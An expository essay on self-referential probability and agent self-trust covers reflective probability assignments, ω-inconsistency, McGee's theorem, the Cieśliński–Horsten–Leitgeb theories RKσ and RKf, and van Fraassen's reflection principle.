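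Nonstandard numbers enter at step 5. Suppose the assignments Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on give H the probabilities 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on. Each assignment that describes one of them gives probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜H⌝) is below 1/2, which is true of the assignment it describes. The limit of these descriptions also gives that statement probability 1, but the statement is now false, because the limit of the probabilities is exactly 1/2. The limit still meets the definition of "describes correctly" in step 2, since that definition only checks strict inequalities that hold of the actual value.

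### The sentence G

Recall the sentence G with

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

Suppose a reflective agent gave G a probability below 1, such as 0.9. By the outer reflection principle, it would be certain that P(⌜G⌝) is between 0.89 and 0.91, and therefore below 1. Since G is equivalent to the claim that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1, the agent would have to give G probability 1, which contradicts the assumed 0.9. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) = 1.

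The agent is certain of G, so it is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. But P(G) is in fact 1, so by the outer reflection principle it is also certain that P(⌜G⌝) is above 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and in general 1 − 1/n for each positive whole number n.

These beliefs are ω-inconsistent. Say that a positive integer n has property F if P(⌜G⌝) is at most 1 − 1/n, and that 0 does not have F. The agent is certain that some number has F, because arithmetic proves that any rational number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some positive integer n. (The argument still works if P can take irrational values, provided we read "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" as "P(⌜G⌝) is below some rational number that is below 1".) But the agent is also certain, for each particular number, that the number does not have F.

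As with the button, no proof can derive a contradiction from these beliefs, because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and a small enough positive shortfall satisfies any finite number. Satisfying all of them requires a positive shortfall smaller than every 1/n, and no such number exists in the standard model.

The agent violates the Gaifman condition by the largest possible amount. It gives probability 1 to "some n has F", but for every n it gives probability 0 to "one of the numbers from 0 to n has F". The gap is 1, the same as for the button agent. Campbell-Moore points out that Christiano's construction and an earlier one by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb both fail the condition badly in this way.

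The agent is also wrong about G. It assigns G probability 1, which makes G false. If we ask whether its probability for G is above 0.99, or above 0.999999, it correctly answers yes. It goes wrong only when we ask whether the probability is below 1, because it answers yes to that too.

In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one reader observed that the agent accepts slightly too many claims of the form "less than" and slightly too few of the form "at most", so we should read its "less than" as "at most". A coauthor of the draft called the limitation modest, because programmers already know not to rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. That comparison is fair for most sentences, but a programmer who avoids exact comparisons has no opinion about their results, while the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1, which is false.

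### How H is milder

The same argument gives P(H) = 1/2 for the sentence H. If the agent assigned H a probability below 1/2, it would be certain that H is true, and if it assigned a probability above 1/2, it would be certain that H is false.

The agent therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that its probability for H is below 1/2, although for every positive n it is certain that the probability is above 1/2 − 1/n. Half of its weight goes to worlds where the probability falls short of 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction, and the other half can go to worlds where the probability is exactly 1/2, which is the true value. Likewise, if Alice satisfied the outer reflection principle, her degree of belief in her promotion would be exactly 0.5, but she would give even odds that it was below 0.5 by an amount too small to measure.

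Let F now be "P(⌜H⌝) is at most 1/2 − 1/n". The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "some n has F" and probability 0 to each instance, so the Gaifman condition fails by 1/2. H shows that the agent assigns positive probability to nonstandard worlds, but unlike G, it does not make the agent certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences.

For any rational threshold c above 0 and up to 1, a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below c" gets probability c and produces a gap of c. The gap is 0.3 for Yudkowsky's 30% sentence and 0.99 for a 99% sentence. The false belief becomes a certainty only at c = 1. But every agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle has both G and H in its language, so none has only the milder problem.

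### A version that a halting oracle could compute

In the original result, only the agent's beliefs about the symbol P fix its meaning. Christiano asked whether an assignment could instead be defined in the agent's existing language and satisfy the reflection principle for that definition. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author answered yes in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. Their assignment is computable with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. An ordinary program could keep revising a guess at each probability. The guesses would approach the right value, but in general the program could not tell how close they were.

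Defining the procedure may let the base theory T prove facts about the probabilities it assigns. If T could prove that the procedure gives some sentence A probability 0.3, then no coherent assignment that respects T could be certain that the procedure gives A a value near 0.6. The set D(Q) in step 3 of the existence proof would then be empty for some Q, and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

Eisenstat and his co-author get around this by designing the procedure so that T cannot prove what it will output. The procedure first searches for a proof in T that it will not produce some particular finite pattern of outputs. If it finds one, it produces exactly that pattern. If T contained such a proof, T could also prove that the procedure finds it and produces the pattern, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot rule out any finite pattern, every D(Q) is nonempty, and a fixed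 point exists. When the search fails, the procedure uses the oracle to construct a fixed point and outputs its values.

We can't do much better than a halting oracle. If a program could compute a coherent assignment over PA to any precision, we could run it on any sentence until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. It would never rule out 1 for a provable sentence or 0 for a refutable one, so it would separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do. Yudkowsky had said the approach needed a version a computer could follow, but no computer can follow this principle exactly while remaining coherent over PA.

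This version also has a worse form of the defect. P now abbreviates a formula about a computation with a halting oracle, so G is a statement of pure arithmetic, and the agent is certain of it although it is false. If T is strong enough to carry out the existence proof, the agent's errors go further:

- T proves that if T is consistent, the procedure outputs a coherent, reflective assignment.
- T also proves that any such assignment gives G probability 1, which makes G false.
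- So T proves that if T is consistent, then G is false.
- The agent is certain of everything T proves, and it is certain of G. So it is certain that T is inconsistent.

The agent ends up believing the same kind of thing about T that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves about PA. In the agent's possible worlds, the procedure's initial search succeeds after a nonstandard number of steps.

The authors admit that hiding the assignment from T weakens its main potential use, since an agent would want its theory to reason about the agent's own probabilities. A commenter doubted that this mattered, because the agent could learn its probabilities by observing them, as long as it did not "dogmatically believe falsehoods about itself". But an agent that is certain of G does dogmatically believe a falsehood, and if T is strong, it believes just as dogmatically that T is inconsistent.

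### McGee's theorem

An agent can avoid the argument from G by giving up the outer reflection principle, but its self-model may still be ω-inconsistent. McGee's 1985 theorem establishes ω-inconsistency without any such principle. The theorem is about truth, but it applies equally well to "has probability 1".

Write Tr(A) for "A is true", leaving out the corner quotes. In symbols, McGee's four rules are:

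- Necessitation: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ Tr(A).
- Consistency: ⊢ Tr(¬A) → ¬Tr(A).
- Implication: ⊢ Tr(A → B) → (Tr(A) → Tr(B)).
- Generalization: if A(n) is true for every number n, then "for every n, A(n)" is true. The theory must prove this as a general statement about all n.

McGee observed that a mechanical function takes a number n and a sentence A and returns the sentence with n truth predicates in front of A. Arithmetic can express this function, so a single sentence of the theory can cover every number of repetitions. Let Tr\*(A) be the sentence "for every n, the result of putting n truth predicates in front of A is true". It amounts to Tr(A), Tr(Tr(A)), Tr(Tr(Tr(A))) and so on, all at once.

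The theory proves two facts about Tr\*: (a) Tr\*(A) → Tr(A), and (b) Tr\*(A) → Tr(Tr\*(A)). Fact (a) is the case n = 0. For (b), suppose Tr\*(A). Then Tr(A) is true, Tr(Tr(A)) is true, and so on for every number of repetitions. These are the instances of the generalization Tr\*(A), so Tr\*(A) is itself true by the generalization rule.

The proof of the theorem, as Stern presents it, is short.

1. ⊢ γ ↔ ¬Tr\*(γ), for some sentence γ that the diagonal lemma supplies.
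2. ⊢ Tr(γ) → Tr(¬Tr\*(γ)), from line 1 by necessitation and implication.
3. ⊢ Tr(γ) → ¬Tr(Tr\*(γ)), from line 2 by consistency.
4. ⊢ Tr(γ) → ¬Tr\*(γ), from line 3 and fact (b).
5. ⊢ Tr\*(γ) → ¬Tr\*(γ), from fact (a) and line 4.
6. ⊢ ¬Tr\*(γ), from line 5.
7. ⊢ γ, from lines 1 and 6.

By line 6, γ fails to be true under some number of truth predicates. But applying necessitation repeatedly to line 7 gives ⊢ Tr(γ), ⊢ Tr(Tr(γ)) and so on, so the theory is ω-inconsistent.

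### Stern's derivation from Löb's theorem

Stern shows that the theorem is Löb's theorem in another form. If we set aside the consistency rule and let the theory use the ω-rule, an inference rule with infinitely many premises, then Tr\* satisfies the three derivability conditions that Löb required of a provability predicate.

Condition 1 holds because, if the theory proves A, necessitation gives Tr(A), Tr(Tr(A)) and so on, and the ω-rule combines them into Tr\*(A). Condition 2, which lets Tr\* pass from an implication and its premise to its conclusion, follows similarly from the implication rule. For condition 3, we start from fact (b), Tr\*(A) → Tr(Tr\*(A)). Necessitation and implication turn it into Tr(Tr\*(A)) → Tr(Tr(Tr\*(A))), and repeating this step adds more truth predicates. So Tr\*(A) implies Tr\*(A) with any finite number of truth predicates in front, and the ω-rule gives Tr\*(A)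 → Tr\*(Tr\*(A)).

Löb's theorem therefore holds for Tr\*. If the theory proves Tr\*(A) → A, it proves A.

Now we restore the consistency rule. The theory proves that 0 ≠ 1 is true, so it proves that 0 = 1 is not true, and by fact (a) it proves ¬Tr\*(0 = 1). It therefore proves Tr\*(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since it disproves the first half. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves 0 = 1.

The contradiction depends on the ω-rule, so in ordinary logic the theory can be both consistent and ω-inconsistent. Stern describes the result as a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and credits Leitgeb with making essentially the same point in 2001. PA avoids ω-inconsistency because it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. McGee's theories prove the corresponding claim about Tr\*, which makes them ω-inconsistent.

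### Countably additive probability

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) studies theories that can express claims about the probabilities of their own sentences, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true". One of them, RKσ, is countably additive, meaning its probabilities obey a law about infinite lists of sentences as well as the finite laws.

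The background of RKσ is a theory of the real numbers, because its infinite law requires limits. The theory adds axioms which say that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 exactly if it holds, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). It includes necessitation, so whatever RKσ proves, it also proves to have probability 1. Finally, it has an axiom for countable additivity:

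P(some n has F) = the limit of P(one of 0 to n has F) as n grows.

This is the Gaifman condition, but now it is a principle that the theory asserts about P.

Each of McGee's rules has a counterpart for probability 1. RKσ includes necessitation directly. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1. If an implication and its premise have probability 1, so does the conclusion. If "n has F" has probability 1 for every n, then "0 to n all have F" also has probability 1 for every n. The limit of these probabilities is 1, so by countable additivity "all n have F" has probability 1 as well. McGee's proof then works with γ equivalent to "for some n, prefixing this sentence with n copies of 'it has probability 1 that' gives a sentence whose probability is not 1".

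Cieśliński and colleagues report that RKσ is consistent, ω-inconsistent and sound for pure mathematics. The consistency proof relies on the fact that any single proof in RKσ uses necessitation only finitely many times. For each finite bound on the number of uses, the corresponding part of RKσ has a natural model, so no proof reaches a contradiction. The ω-inconsistency appears only in the whole theory, which has no such bound.

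RKσ has no rule that makes an agent aware of its intermediate probabilities. An agent that accepted RKσ could give rain a probability of 0.7 without knowing it, and would still be certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences about its own probabilities.

### Has the Löbian obstacle gone away?

The argument from G and McGee's theorem both use a sentence equivalent to a denial of something about itself, which the agent ends up accepting or the theory ends up proving. Self-description then yields infinitely many further claims. In the argument from G, each one puts P(⌜G⌝) closer to 1, and in McGee's theorem, each one adds another "it is true that". Each claim is compatible with the original sentence, but all of them together are not, unless there are nonstandard numbers.

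The arguments differ in what they assume. The argument from G assumes that an assignment is coherent and satisfies the outer reflection principle. These conditions describe the agent from outside, and it need not believe them or even be able to state them. The agent can start with a theory as sound as PA, and the ω-inconsistency then comes from the other sentences it is certain of. McGee's theorem concerns what a theory itself proves, so in that case the theorems are ω-inconsistent.

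A reflective assignment violates the Gaifman condition, whereas RKσ includes the condition and is ω-inconsistent as a result. A coherent agent that was certain of every theorem of RKσ would be certain that its probabilities satisfy the condition, but they would violate it, with a gap of 1 for the property in McGee's proof.

Removing countable additivity from RKσ restores ω-consistency, as Cieśliński and colleagues show for a similar system. But this change does not help an agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle, because the argument from G does not assume countable additivity.

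Part of the Löbian obstacle remains unchanged. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent theory with necessitation and the finite laws of probability can prove the general statement "whatever this theory proves has probability 1", even though the statement ought to be true. Suppose a theory did prove it, and let B be equivalent to "this theory proves B, but B does not have probability 1". The general statement contradicts B, so the theory proves ¬B. By necessitation, the theory also proves that ¬B has probability 1, and therefore that B has probability 0. It then follows from the general statement, within the theory, that the theory does not prove B. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, the theory has proved its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

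The same steps still work if we replace "has probability 1" with "has probability above 99%", so the change doesn't help. Such an agent can be confident in each theorem as it comes up, but it can't prove in advance that it will be confident in all of them. The reactor controller was seeking this kind of general assurance about its successor.

A reflective agent can discuss its own probabilities without a hierarchy of ever weaker theories, and the imprecision in its self-knowledge blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. But part of the obstacle remains in a different form. If the agent could use the ω-rule, it would infer from "P(⌜G⌝) is above 1 − 1/n" for each n that P(⌜G⌝) is not below 1, which contradicts its certainty of G. The rule would remove the imprecision, just as it restores Löb's theorem in Stern's derivation. So the agent avoids contradiction only because it can't combine infinitely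 many of its beliefs in one inference. It is certain of something false about itself, and it can't discover the mistake by any finite amount of reasoning from its own certainties.

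## Can such an agent trust its present and future judgments?

An agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle has almost perfect knowledge of its own probabilities, but it has to give probability zero to the true claim that it is coherent and reflective. It also can't adopt every future judgment when it learns what that judgment will be, because the truth of some sentences depends on how confident the agent will be in them. The agent can still be right about every question of arithmetic, with its errors limited to claims about itself.

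### Can the agent believe that it is reflective?

The outer reflection principle describes the agent from outside. The inner reflection principle is the corresponding sentence in the agent's own language:

for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(⌜A⌝) < b, then P(⌜a < P(⌜A⌝) < b⌝) = 1.

Because sentences have code numbers, this is a single sentence about numbers and P. If an agent believed this sentence, it would trust its self-knowledge in general, instead of one probability at a time.

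*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the draft by Christiano and his coauthors, explains that a reflective agent need not know that it is reflective, and that being certain of it leads to a contradiction. In fact, any coherent agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle must give probability zero to the sentence "P is coherent and the inner reflection principle holds", where coherence includes giving probability 1 to whatever the agent's theory proves.

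The proof uses the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. The agent gives G probability 1, because under the outer reflection principle any lower value would make it certain of G.
2. The agent's theory proves that if R holds, then P(⌜G⌝) = 1. Suppose that R holds and that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. By inner reflection, the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1. The theory proves that this sentence is equivalent to G, so by coherence G has probability 1 too, which contradicts the assumption.
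3. If P(⌜G⌝) = 1, then G is false. So the theory proves that if R holds, G is false.
4. A coherent agent can't give R a higher probability than it gives to "G is false". It gives "G is false" probability 0, so it gives R probability 0.

Line 2 repeats, inside the agent's theory, our reasoning about the agent in line 1. We conclude that the agent's probability for G is 1 and that G is therefore false. If the agent believed R, it would reach the same conclusion, but it is already certain of G, so it rejects R.

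The agent can still be certain of its own coherence. The existence proof for reflective assignments works with this extra requirement, because every assignment it considers is coherent. Such an agent is certain that it is coherent but not reflective, and it has a specific exception in mind. It is certain that its probability for G is below 1, and that it gives the same probability to G and to the sentence "my probability for G is below 1", since the two are provably equivalent. So it believes something like "My probability for G is below 1, but I'm not completely sure that it is." Both halves are wrong, because its probability for G is 1, and it is completely sure that this probability is below 1.

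A second agent doesn't have this difficulty. Let Q be a coherent, reflective assignment. R is true in the standard model of arithmetic when the symbol P stands for Q. A second agent that is certain of everything true in that model is certain that Q is reflective, which Q itself can't believe, and has no false beliefs about Q or the ordinary numbers.

### Could the agent learn to trust itself?

If R could have a small positive probability, the agent might acquire self-trust by learning. Suppose it initially gave R a probability of 1%, and its designers then convinced it with a proof that R holds. It would condition on R, replacing its probability for each sentence A with P(A and R)/P(R). The agent would then be certain that its old probability assignment was coherent and reflective. This resembles the step from T₀ to T₁ in the hierarchy of theories, and the agent could perhaps repeat it, gaining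 more strength each time.

But P(R) is zero, so the division is undefined. Other evidence can't raise the probability of R, because for any E with positive probability, the probability of R given E is at most P(R)/P(E), which is zero. Even if the agent checked a million of its own probabilities against its beliefs about them and found that they all matched, the probability of R would stay at zero.

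A natural response is to weaken the inner principle. Choose a small margin ε, such as 0.001, and consider the claim that if P(⌜A⌝) lies between a and b, then the agent is more than 1 − ε confident that it lies between a − ε and b + ε. For each particular A, a and b, a reflective agent is certain of this claim:

- If the agent gives probability zero to P(⌜A⌝) lying between a and b, it is certain that the claim holds, since its first half is false.
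- Otherwise, its actual probability for A lies between a and b inclusive, because a reflective agent is never badly wrong about its own probabilities. So it lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε, and the agent is certain that it does.
- The agent's probability for this wider statement is therefore 1, which is above 1 − ε. By the outer reflection principle again, it is certain that its probability for the wider statement is above 1 − ε.

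To trust its self-knowledge in general, however, the agent would have to be certain that the claim holds for all A, a and b at once, and as with the button, being certain of every instance isn't enough. Christiano apparently had a proof that no reflective agent can be certain of the general claim when ε is small enough, but he doesn't seem to have published it, and it may only rule out certainty of a slightly stronger claim. The proof was meant to build a liar-like sentence from a continuous function that moves every point by at least some fixed distance. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, no such function exists on the space of possible probabilities for finitely many sentences, so the construction would presumably have to involve infinitely many. That could explain why the agent can safely be certain of each instance but not of the generalization.

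Letting ε vary from sentence to sentence might also help, but nobody has found a good rule for choosing it. The *Walkthrough* leaves open whether any version of the principle is true of the agent, is believed by the agent, and still captures what makes reflection interesting.

### RKf, a theory without the defect

We can also start with a weaker theory of probability that isn't ω-inconsistent, and see what an agent could add to it about its own beliefs. Cieśliński and colleagues propose RKf, which is RKσ without countable additivity. It keeps the finite laws of probability, the rule of necessitation, and the axiom that a purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 if and only if it holds.

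RKf doesn't include the principle "if A has probability 1, then A", because the principle would contradict necessitation. Cieśliński and colleagues don't regard this as a loss. To them, it seems reasonable to be certain of simple observations even though nothing guarantees that those observations are true. They also reject the rule that would let an agent assert A after proving that A has probability 1.

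The theorems of RKf are all true of some probability assignment over the ordinary numbers, so RKf is ω-consistent. We can build such an assignment in stages, following a construction that Cieśliński and colleagues use for a closely related theory of truth. We start by giving every sentence probability 0. At each later stage, a sentence gets probability 1 if it is true when P stands for the previous stage's assignment, and 0 otherwise. "0 = 0" gets probability 1 at stage 1 and keeps it. "P(0 = 0) = 1" (leaving out the corner quotes) gets probability 1 at stage 2 and keeps it. G alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If a sentence's probability eventually stops changing, the final assignment gives the sentence that value. It gives the other sentences 1 or 0 in any way that keeps all the sentences with probability 1 consistent with one another.

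This assignment shows why we have to distinguish a theory from an agent it describes. The sentence γ from McGee's argument is equivalent to "for some n, prefixing this sentence with n copies of 'it has probability 1 that' gives a sentence whose probability is not 1". At stage k, the sentence with k copies doesn't have probability 1, so γ is true at every stage and its probability settles on 1. But the probability of each particular prefixed sentence also settles on 1, since it differs from 1 only at early stages. An agent with the final assignment is therefore certain that, for some n, the sentence with n copies doesn't have probability 1, and also certain, for each particular n, that it does. RKf is ω-consistent and its theorems are true of this assignment, but the set of sentences the agent is certain of is ω-inconsistent.

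### What the agent can't add about itself

RKf allows an agent very few general beliefs about its own certainty. Consider positive introspection, the principle that if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1. In words, an agent that is certain of A is certain that it is certain of A. Adding this to RKf as an axiom produces a contradiction:

1. Suppose P(G) = 1.
2. By positive introspection, P(P(G) = 1) = 1.
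3. The theory proves that "P(G) = 1" is equivalent to the denial of G, so the denial of G also has probability 1.
4. Then G has probability 0, which contradicts line 1. So the theory proves P(G) < 1.
5. This is equivalent to G, so the theory proves G.
6. By necessitation, the theory proves P(G) = 1, which contradicts line 4.

Löb's theorem leads to the same result. Positive introspection is the third derivability condition, with "has probability 1" in place of "PA proves", and RKf already satisfies the other two. With positive introspection added, Löb's theorem would hold for "has probability 1". Since RKf already proves that 0 = 1 does not have probability 1, it would then prove 0 = 1, as in Stern's derivation.

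*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) makes a similar argument about belief without degrees. If Löb's theorem applies to an agent's beliefs, the seemingly harmless principle that it never believes a contradiction makes the logic inconsistent. Standard logics of belief often include common knowledge, which the paper describes as self-referential because something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. This weakens the defense that these logics avoid the problem because they don't contain self-referential sentences.

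Cieśliński and colleagues consider several other principles, only one of which can be added to RKf. Each principle below would have to hold for every sentence A.

| Principle | Can RKf have it as an axiom? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive introspection: if P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1 | No | The proof above |
| Negative introspection: if P(A) < 1, then P(P(A) < 1) = 1 | No | It implies P(G) = 1, so G is false; by necessitation, P(G) = 0 |
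| Converse of negative introspection: if P(P(A) < 1) = 1, then P(A) < 1 | No | It implies P(G) < 1, so G is true; by necessitation, P(G) = 1 |
| If this theory proves A, then P(A) = 1 | No | The theory would prove its own consistency |
| Transparency: if P(P(A) = 1) = 1, then P(A) = 1 | Yes | Cieśliński and colleagues derive its consistency from earlier work on believability |

Transparency means that an agent that is certain of being certain really is certain. Every agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle is transparent, because if it gives any positive probability to its probability for A being exactly 1, then its probability for A is 1. But such an agent violates the converse of negative introspection, because it is certain that its probability for G is below 1 when that probability is in fact 1.

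The results in the table concern axioms, to which necessitation applies. They don't rule out a principle being true of an agent whose theory is RKf. In the proof above, line 6 requires the agent to be certain of a consequence of positive introspection. If positive introspection merely happens to be true of the agent, the proof stops at line 5, where G is true and the agent is less than certain of it. As with inner reflection, the problem arises when the agent believes the principle.

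### Trusting a proof after learning that it exists

The fourth principle in the table requires the agent to know in advance that it is certain of everything it can prove. Self-trust seems to require less. It would be enough for the agent to become certain of a sentence on learning that its theory proves it, so that P(A given that this theory proves A) = 1 whenever the condition has positive probability. Cieśliński and colleagues list as an open question whether any consistent extension of RKf can prove this for every A.

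The answer appears to be no, because RKf has an axiom that a mathematical sentence has probability 1 exactly if it holds. Let A be "0 = 1". A has probability 0, so it still has probability 0 given any condition with positive probability. By the principle, "this theory proves 0 = 1" can't be such a condition, so its probability is 0. Since that sentence is purely mathematical, the theory can infer from the axiom that it does not prove 0 = 1. If a computer could list the theory's axioms, the theory is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

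The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can be mistaken or uncertain about mathematics. Such an agent could assign probability 0 to its theory being inconsistent without being able to prove it consistent. The principle may still be a workable form of trust for these agents.

### Trusting tomorrow's judgment

So far, the agent has been judging its present beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about future ones in 1984. If P₀ gives the agent's probabilities today and P₁ gives its probabilities tomorrow, then

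P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r.

This is self-trust written as an equation. As Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, puts it, the agent treats its future self as an expert.

David Christensen and William Talbott gave well-known counterexamples. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take it tomorrow, you shouldn't become 99% confident today. Talbott described someone eating spaghetti who expects to forget the meal and later estimate, from her usual habits, a 10% chance that she had spaghetti that night. She shouldn't lower her confidence to 10% while she is eating it.

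Briggs answers these cases by restricting van Fraassen's principle to agents who are certain that they will learn only truths and will update by conditioning on them. Under some idealizing assumptions, the restricted principle follows from the laws of probability. An agent that is nearly certain of updating well should come close to obeying the original principle. But those assumptions include perfect introspection, which an agent with sentences like G and H in its language can't have.

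Perfect introspection implies the same-time form of van Fraassen's principle, in which P₀ and P₁ are the same assignment P: if P(P(A) = r) is above zero, then P(A given that P(A) = r) = r. Van Fraassen thought that this part of his view was "uncontroversial". Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf can't include it as an axiom:

1. Suppose that P(P(G) = 1) is above zero. By the principle, G has probability 1 given that P(G) = 1.
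2. But if P(G) = 1, then G is false, so G has probability 0 given that P(G) = 1. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves that P(P(G) = 1) = 0.
3. "P(G) = 1" is equivalent to the denial of G, so the denial of G has probability 0, and G has probability 1.
4. The theory has now proved P(G) = 1. By necessitation, it also proves P(P(G) = 1) = 1, which contradicts line 2.

Without necessitation, the argument ends at line 3, with an agent that gives G probability 1 and is certain that it doesn't. The outer reflection principle produces the same mistake. The agent in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* treats the 30% sentence similarly, assigning all its belief to values slightly below and slightly above 0.3 and none to exactly 0.3. It satisfies the same-time principle for this sentence only because it rules out the true value.

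An agent may learn nothing between today and tomorrow and have no other reason to change its mind. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that its probabilities then stay the same, so van Fraassen's principle about trust in future judgments reduces to the same-time form. But since the proof relies on necessitation, this argument applies only to an agent that is certain of the principle and certain that its probabilities won't change.

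A related principle fails without either assumption. The principle is that if you learn that your probability for A tomorrow will be between a and b inclusive, your probability for A now should be in that range too. Cieśliński and colleagues credit Campbell-Moore with proving that this conflicts with RKf. A variant of Alice's case illustrates the problem. Her boss will promote her if and only if, at noon tomorrow, her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and Alice knows this.

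- Suppose she gives some chance to being at least 1/2 confident tomorrow. Given that she will be, she won't get the promotion, so her conditional probability for it is 0. The principle requires it to be at least 1/2.
- She must therefore be certain that she will be less than 1/2 confident tomorrow, which means that she is certain of the promotion today. But the principle says that, given a degree of belief between 0 and 1/2 tomorrow, her probability today should be at most 1/2. She is already certain of that condition, so her probability given it is still 1.

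Alice breaks the principle either way. By the diagonal lemma, any agent whose language can describe the probabilities it will assign tomorrow has a sentence that works like the promotion.

Briggs discusses counterexamples to van Fraassen's principle in which the future self is drugged, forgetful or misled. Tomorrow's Alice can be free of all these defects. If today's Alice learns that she will be 70% confident tomorrow, she should still conclude that she won't be promoted, no matter how well tomorrow's Alice reasons.

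Alice can follow a weaker principle, which requires only that her probability today equal the average of her possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be 49% or 51% confident tomorrow. She will be promoted in the first case and not in the second, so her probability of promotion today should be 50%, which matches the average. The algorithms in *Logical Induction* (2016) treat sentences of this kind similarly. None of these arguments rules out following the full principle for beliefs about rain or other matters that don't depend on her opinions.

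### Does the agent need to know what it thinks?

Even without self-referential sentences, the weaker principle can fail for an agent that doesn't know its own beliefs. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider an agent about to toss a fair coin. She will become certain of heads if it lands heads, and stay 50% confident of heads if it lands tails. Her average probability for heads after the toss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but her probability now is 0.5.

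If the coin lands tails, she can't infer this from her own uncertainty, because she doesn't know that she is uncertain. She gives a 50% chance to the possibility that the coin landed heads and she is certain of it. The same-time principle therefore fails too, because the coin must have landed tails if her probability for heads is 0.5. Zollman and Dorst note that, in models of this kind, an agent who satisfies the same-time principle for every proposition must know her own probabilities exactly.

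If this agent learns today what she will believe tomorrow, she shouldn't adopt that belief now. For example, if she learns that she will be 50% confident of heads, she should conclude that the coin will land tails. But she has good reason to let her future self make her decisions. Suppose somebody offers her a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Today the bet has an expected value of −$0.50, so she would refuse it. Tomorrow she will accept it if the coin lands heads and refuse it otherwise. Waiting until tomorrow to decide is therefore worth $0.50 to her.

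Zollman and Dorst say that an agent *values* her future probabilities if, for every decision, she would be at least as happy to make it using those probabilities as using her current ones. The coin agent values tomorrow's probabilities, because tomorrow she will either know how the coin landed or believe what she believes today. For agents with perfect introspection, valuing future probabilities is equivalent to satisfying van Fraassen's principle. An agent without it can value her future probabilities even when she violates the principle. An agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor may need only this weaker kind of trust.

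It is less clear how long a failure of introspection can last. A bookmaker could try to exploit the coin agent by buying from her today, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Tomorrow, if she announces a price of 50 cents, he sells her two more such tickets at that price, and if she announces $1, he does nothing. She loses 50 cents however the coin lands. But she can avoid the loss if she knows that her announcements match her beliefs. When she notices that she is about to announce 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails and change her price. Zollman and Dorst conclude that failures of introspection tend to disappear as soon as the agent acts, unless the link between her beliefs and her actions is noisy.

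Self-referential sentences don't allow this kind of correction. An agent that learns its own probability for a coin toss can revise it without changing how the coin landed, but revising its probability for H can change whether H is true, because H is equivalent to "my probability for H is below 1/2". If the agent discovers from its own behavior that its probability for H is exactly 1/2, it will conclude that H is false and lower its probability to 0, which makes H true. With G, the agent is certain that its probability for G isn't exactly 1. If its behavior showed that the probability was 1, the agent would have observed something to which it gave probability 0, and it couldn't use conditioning to work out what to believe next.

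### Which judgments stay reliable?

A reflective agent's errors about itself require worlds with nonstandard numbers, but those worlds can still agree with the standard model on every sentence of arithmetic. The compactness argument that shows PA has a nonstandard model also shows that the set of all arithmetic sentences true of the ordinary numbers has one.

A reflective agent can assign all its probability to worlds like this. In the existence proof, we can start with all the true sentences of arithmetic instead of PA. No computer could list them, but the proof doesn't require that. The resulting assignment satisfies the outer reflection principle and gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. It also gives probability 1 to G, and therefore to every sentence in an ω-inconsistent set of sentences about P.

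Similarly, RKσ's theorems about P are ω-inconsistent, but its theorems of pure mathematics are all true. RKσ is also mathematically stronger than RKf. Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf proves no mathematics beyond its background theory. RKσ proves at least as much arithmetic as the first ω levels of ramified analysis, a hierarchy of theories about sets of numbers in which each level defines its sets from those below. RKσ therefore proves that PA is consistent. So an agent could learn true mathematics from RKσ that RKf might not provide, while being misled about its own probabilities.

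The separation between arithmetic and the self depends on P being a new symbol, and in the version by Eisenstat and his co-author it isn't one. Their version is a more realistic warning for an AI, because what a program will output is an arithmetical question. An AI that understood itself as a particular program couldn't keep its beliefs about itself separate from its mathematics.

The agent also correctly judges every comparison between one of its own probabilities and a rational number, except when the two are equal. The same is true of any finite combination of these comparisons, such as "my probability for rain is above 0.6 and my probability for snow is below 0.1".

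The agent's judgments about exact ties are less safe, as G shows. It can also misjudge general claims about infinitely many comparisons, even when it gets each comparison right. For example, "For every positive n, my probability for G is above 1 − 1/n" is true, and the agent is certain of every instance, but it gives the general claim probability 0. It also gives probability 0 to R, the true generalization that it is coherent and reflective.

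An agent would need generalizations like these to approve its own way of reasoning before seeing every conclusion it leads to. It can correctly report that it is nearly certain of particular theorems, but it gets the wrong answer when it asks whether it can rely on its self-knowledge in every case.

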